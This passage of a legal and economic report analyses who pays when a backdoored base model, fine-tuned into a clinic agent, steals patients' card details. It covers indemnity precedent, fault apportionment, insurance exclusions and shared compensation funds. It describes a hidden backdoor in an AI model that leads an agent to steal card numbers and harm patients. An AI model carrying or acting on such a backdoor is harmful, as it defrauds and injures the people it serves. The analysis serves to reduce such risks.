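Apache 2.0 lets a fine-tuner that redistributes the model offer its customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf. The fine-tuner must then protect the developer from any claims that result from that warranty, which can include covering the developer's costs.

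Paying customers can get better terms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google Cloud introduced an indemnity for intellectual property claims in 2023. That kind of indemnity would not cover stolen card details, and it is unclear whether any supplier offers one for hidden malicious behaviour. A large customer could try to negotiate one, but Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with the Chinese developers of the models they used, so they had no contract to add it to.

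### How Showa Denko took over its customers' lawsuits

L-tryptophan is an amino acid that people took as a supplement for insomnia and depression. In 1989, many users developed eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, which causes severe muscle pain and a sharp rise in one type of white blood cell. *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (1990) reports 1,531 cases nationwide, including 27 deaths, as of July 10, 1990. According to Alexander Law Group, nationwide litigation linked the epidemic to contaminated L-tryptophan from Showa Denko, a Japanese company that supplied the ingredient to American supplement makers.

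Injured people sued companies throughout the L-tryptophan supply chain. A Virginia woman sued the manufacturer and several suppliers and distributors, according to the Roanoke Times' *Second Suit Filed Over L-Tryptophan*. In a case summarized on Leagle, 25 people sued Showa Denko, its American subsidiary and the drugstore chain Revco.

The companies that had sold the supplements wanted Showa Denko to cover their losses. In September 1992, its subsidiary Showa Denko America signed an agreement with one of these companies, LHP Holdings, in partial settlement of LHP's claim for indemnity (Showa Denko America, 1992). Neither side admitted liability. Showa Denko America agreed to pay judgments and settlements if something in its ingredient had caused the injury. It also agreed to pay defence costs as they arose, in return for control of the defence. The protection extended to LHP's customers if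 they cooperated.

LHP did not have to show which substance in the ingredient was harmful. This helped because scientists found several suspicious impurities but never conclusively identified the cause. A similar promise for a model could require payment once tests showed that the backdoor came with the base model, even if nobody knew who had planted it.

To make sure money would be available, the agreement also had Showa Denko America provide a $20 million letter of credit (a bank's commitment to pay) and restore the full amount within 30 days of any withdrawal. Other customers could draw on the same money. An independent lawyer reviewed requests for payment and could approve a valid one if Showa Denko America did not answer within ten business days. The agreement depended on a guaranty from the Japanese parent company, so LHP did not have to rely only on a subsidiary.

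Some events removed LHP's automatic right to full payment:

- LHP or one of its customers had sold L-tryptophan after set dates in spring 1990, and the sale was a cause of the injury.
- Someone had added a substance to the product, or tampered with it, while LHP or its customer held it, and this was a cause of the injury.

The two companies would then negotiate a fair division or go to arbitration. If a model supplier copied the clause about added substances, it could argue that all fine-tuning was an addition, especially if a dormant backdoor appeared only after it. A better clause would treat ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data as an expected use and exclude only changes that introduced harmful behaviour.

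LHP also agreed not to sue Showa Denko America over these claims while the agreement lasted, and to settle them only with the company's consent. Showa Denko America did not have to cover punitive damages for LHP's own conduct. LHP could hire an additional lawyer at its own expense, but it lost its indemnity for any claim on which it refused to let the shared lawyer represent it.

Showa Denko appears to have offered similar terms to several customers. Showa Denko America's *Restated Standard Indemnity Agreement* (1993), signed with the supplement company Schiff Products, has the same main provisions. These agreements were possible because the supplier was known and could provide security. The companies that sold contaminated heparin could not make such an agreement with whoever added the OSCS, because nobody identified them.

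### Dividing the clinics' $10 million

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to an unknown person who planted the backdoor, 20% to a foreign developer that cannot be made to pay, 25% to the fine-tuner and 5% to a repackager. How much the fine-tuner and the repackager owe depends on how the law treats the 70% that cannot be collected.

| Rule | Patients recover | Fine-tuner's final cost | Repackager's final cost |
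|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $3 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Joint and several liability, with contribution limited to each company's original share | $10 million | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Joint and several liability, with uncollectable shares spread by fault | $10 million | $8.33 million | $1.67 million |

Under the own-share rule, patients would recover an average of $15,000 of the $50,000 lost at each clinic. Under basic joint and several liability, they could collect everything from the fine-tuner, which would then recover only $0.5 million from the repackager. Spreading the missing shares uses this formula:

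company's cost = its fault ÷ total fault of those who can pay × loss

The fine-tuner therefore pays 25/30 of the $10 million, and the repackager pays 5/30. American courts and legislatures have used this method. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the court refused to split an insolvent defendant's share equally between two other defendants, whose shares instead rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

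This seems the fairest way to divide the missing money between the fine-tuner and the repackager, but it may achieve little in practice. If the repackager is a volunteer with only $50,000, the fine-tuner pays $9.95 million under either version of joint and several liability.

Even the own-share rule can produce different results. Some states do not let a jury assign fault to an unidentified person. There, the planter would have no share, the other shares would double, and the patients would recover $5 million from the fine-tuner and $1 million from the repackager. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* recommends that a company that failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong be liable for both its own share and the wrongdoer's. If a court applied that rule only to the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner would owe $7.5 million, and the patients would recover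 $8 million in total.

### How these rules affect the incentive to check

The division of losses also affects how much each company spends on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economic analysis of accident law to AI supply chains. This theory predicts that a company able to reduce a harm will spend too little on preventing it if the company does not bear enough of the loss.

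Suppose liability is strict, so that a precaution saves a company money only by preventing thefts. The fine-tuner could spend $100,000 to limit the agent's access to card numbers, which would cut the chance of the $10 million theft by two percentage points. The repackager could spend $20,000 on better controls with the same effect. Each precaution would reduce the expected loss by $200,000, so both are worth taking.

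| Rule | Fine-tuner's expected saving | Repackager's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Own share only | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint liability, original shares | $190,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint liability, missing shares spread | $167,000 | $33,000 |

Both companies save more than they spend only when the missing shares are spread. These numbers are invented, and a volunteer with few assets might not respond to the threat of a $1.67 million bill. But the example shows how joint liability can give a fine-tuner good reason to take precautions while giving the repackager too little.

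Making the developer liable has less predictable effects. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which liability gives the developer a direct reason to want more safety but also reduces profits throughout the chain, leaving less money to spend on safety. A developer that charges for access can pass its costs on through higher fees, but one that releases its models for free cannot, so it might start charging or stop releasing them.

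### How jurors might assign the percentages

The fault percentages could be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI. About a third blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of its share to the victim or the person using the AI, instead of giving it all to the company that deployed it. Some of that movement would have happened if everyone's share had grown in proportion, but 27% of responses shifted more blame to the victim or user than proportional growth would explain.

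A jury in the clinic case might similarly blame a clinic for relying on the agent. Under the own-share rule, patients could then collect less if the clinic has little money. Joint liability would protect patients from that shortfall, but not from a finding that they were at fault themselves.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring for any company that fears jurors would exploit joint liability by inventing a little fault for the richest defendant. After participants learned about joint liability or a rule that penalises victims for their own fault, their answers crossed the relevant threshold in ten of 258 cases, compared with three of 131 in the comparison group. However, a combined analysis found a small average shift in favour of victims, and participants worked alone online, whereas real jurors deliberate together.

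Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint liability for companies and people who negligently deploy or use generative AI. They did not ask participants to judge a separate base model developer, because they expected developers and deployers to divide their risks by contract. That expectation is reasonable when both are large companies with a commercial agreement, but it does not fit a fine-tuner that downloaded a model from a stranger.

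### If a solvent developer planted the backdoor

Now suppose investigators discover that the developer planted the backdoor, and the developer can pay. The unknown planter's 50% and the developer's 20% become a single 70% share. The patients can probably collect the whole $10 million from the developer, because many states that restrict joint liability still apply it to intentional wrongs.

If the fine-tuner had already paid the patients, it could claim $7 million from the developer and $0.5 million from the repackager, and would bear the remaining $2.5 million itself. If the fine-tuner had taken reasonable care and was liable only for selling a defective product, it could seek indemnity for the full $10 million. The licence would be a poor defence for the developer in either case.

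If the developer paid first, it might be unable to recover anything from the fine-tuner, because many states deny contribution to anyone who caused the harm intentionally. A careless fine-tuner could therefore pay $2.5 million or nothing, depending on whom the patients collected from first. That result is hard to justify as fair between victims and companies, but the rule prevents a developer from planting a backdoor and then recovering money from a customer that failed to find it.

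### What insurers cover and exclude

A fine-tuner that cannot recover from anyone else may look to its insurer. Until recently, ordinary policies often covered AI losses simply because they did not mention AI. In January 2026, ISO, an organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) summarises the three forms:

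| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under product liability cover |

According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the definition in the CG 40 47 exclusion includes machine-learning models that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which would include the clinic agent. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions in such exclusions do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from outside services. A fine-tuner therefore could not count on keeping its insurance cover just because the backdoor came from someone else's model.

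These exclusions matter most for the patient who lost a kidney after the agent cancelled her appointment, because general liability insurance often would not have covered purely financial losses from card fraud anyway. For the theft, the fine-tuner would probably look to cyber insurance or technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty technology services. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover for now, but says that insurers are narrowing different policies separately, which can leave a loss covered by none of them. An insurer might argue, for example, that nobody broke into the fine-tuner's computers because the company installed the backdoored model itself.

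It is hard to tell how widespread the exclusions are. In July 2026, an ISO executive did not know how many insurers had adopted the new forms. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement from "admitted" insurers, meaning those licensed by the states where they sell.

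Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found eight products publicly described as covering data poisoning. AXA XL offers this cover as an add-on to its cyber insurance for companies developing their own generative AI models. A company fine-tuning a base model would need to check whether the add-on covers data poisoned before the company downloaded the model. Leung and colleagues caution that they studied public descriptions, so the contracts may cover less.

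The limits may also be too low. Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance, advertises coverage of up to $25 million per customer but only $5 million per model. The clinic agent runs on one model, so even if Armilla's policy covered the theft, at least half of the $10 million would remain uninsured.

Insurers have an even bigger problem if many customers use the same base model. If 1,000 fine-tuners faced independent one-in-1,000 annual risks of a $10 million loss, premiums of $10,000 each would cover the one claim an insurer would expect in a typical year. If a shared backdoor caused all 1,000 to claim at once, those premiums would still cover only one claim. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covered this accumulation of losses across many insured companies.

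Insurance could still encourage better checks. Before covering a fine-tuner, an insurer could require hash records, tests of the base model and limits on what an agent can reach. Leung and colleagues recommend checking whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The clinic agent has all three, so an insurer could require the fine-tuner to remove at least one.

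### Shared funds and compulsory insurance

When nobody can trace the culprit or collect from them, legislators could make many companies share the loss. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests three existing US schemes that AI supply chains could follow: the Superfund law for polluted sites, the vaccine injury fund and the nuclear insurance pool. The paper does not work out how any of them would apply to a backdoor, so the details below are inferences from how the schemes operate.

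Under Superfund, a polluter may have to pay for the whole clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. This is often harsher than the rule Hilbert describes, which makes each polluter liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted evidence that two railway companies were responsible for only 9% of the clean-up costs. The main polluter had gone out of business, so the government had to pay most of the costs.

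A similar rule for backdoors would give every company a strong reason to keep good records. A repackager could use hashes to prove that it passed on an unchanged file, and a fine-tuner could keep a copy of the model it downloaded to show that the backdoor was already there. But a small company could be liable for the entire $10 million because it lost its records, even if it did nothing to cause the theft. The rule would be especially hard to apply to a dormant backdoor, because the base model and the fine-tuning both contributed and there may be no reasonable way to separate their effects.

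The vaccine fund collects a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. People can receive compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, but they normally have to claim from the fund before suing. Hilbert notes that about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Paying claims without such a finding could help a patient whose clinic kept no logs, though an AI fund would need some way to reject claims for ordinary card fraud.

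Like any flat levy, this tax would give companies little reason to check for backdoors. Vaccine makers still have to satisfy regulators, who license vaccines and inspect factories, but no regulator does the equivalent for most open-weight models. An AI fund could charge fine-tuners less if they used signed models and limited their agents' access, and it could verify both precautions.

Under the nuclear scheme, American reactor operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. Operators therefore have a reason to monitor one another, and since 1979 the industry has run an institute that inspects its plants.

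A pool of fine-tuners could likewise pay for independent testing of the base models its members use. But the United States has fewer than 100 operating reactors, while there are thousands of fine-tuners, and a pool could not easily monitor many of them or charge them after a disaster. A nuclear accident also usually affects one plant, so the other operators can still pay. One backdoored model could harm many members' customers at once, and those members would all need the pool's money at the same time. The pool would therefore have to limit how many members relied on the same base model, or collect much of the money in advance.

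Compulsory insurance would be simpler. If every company selling an agent that handles payments had to carry $5 million of cover, the patients would recover at least half of their $10 million loss, provided the policy covered backdoors and the fine-tuner was liable for the full amount. Insurers could also refuse to cover companies that ignored basic precautions. At present, however, a mandate could force small companies out of the market if they could not buy a policy that covers AI losses. It also would not further deter anonymous uploaders, because they would be no easier to find.

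Hilbert presents pooled compensation as an addition to fault-based liability. A fund could therefore pay patients first and then recover the money from a developer that planted a backdoor or a fine-tuner that ignored a clear warning.
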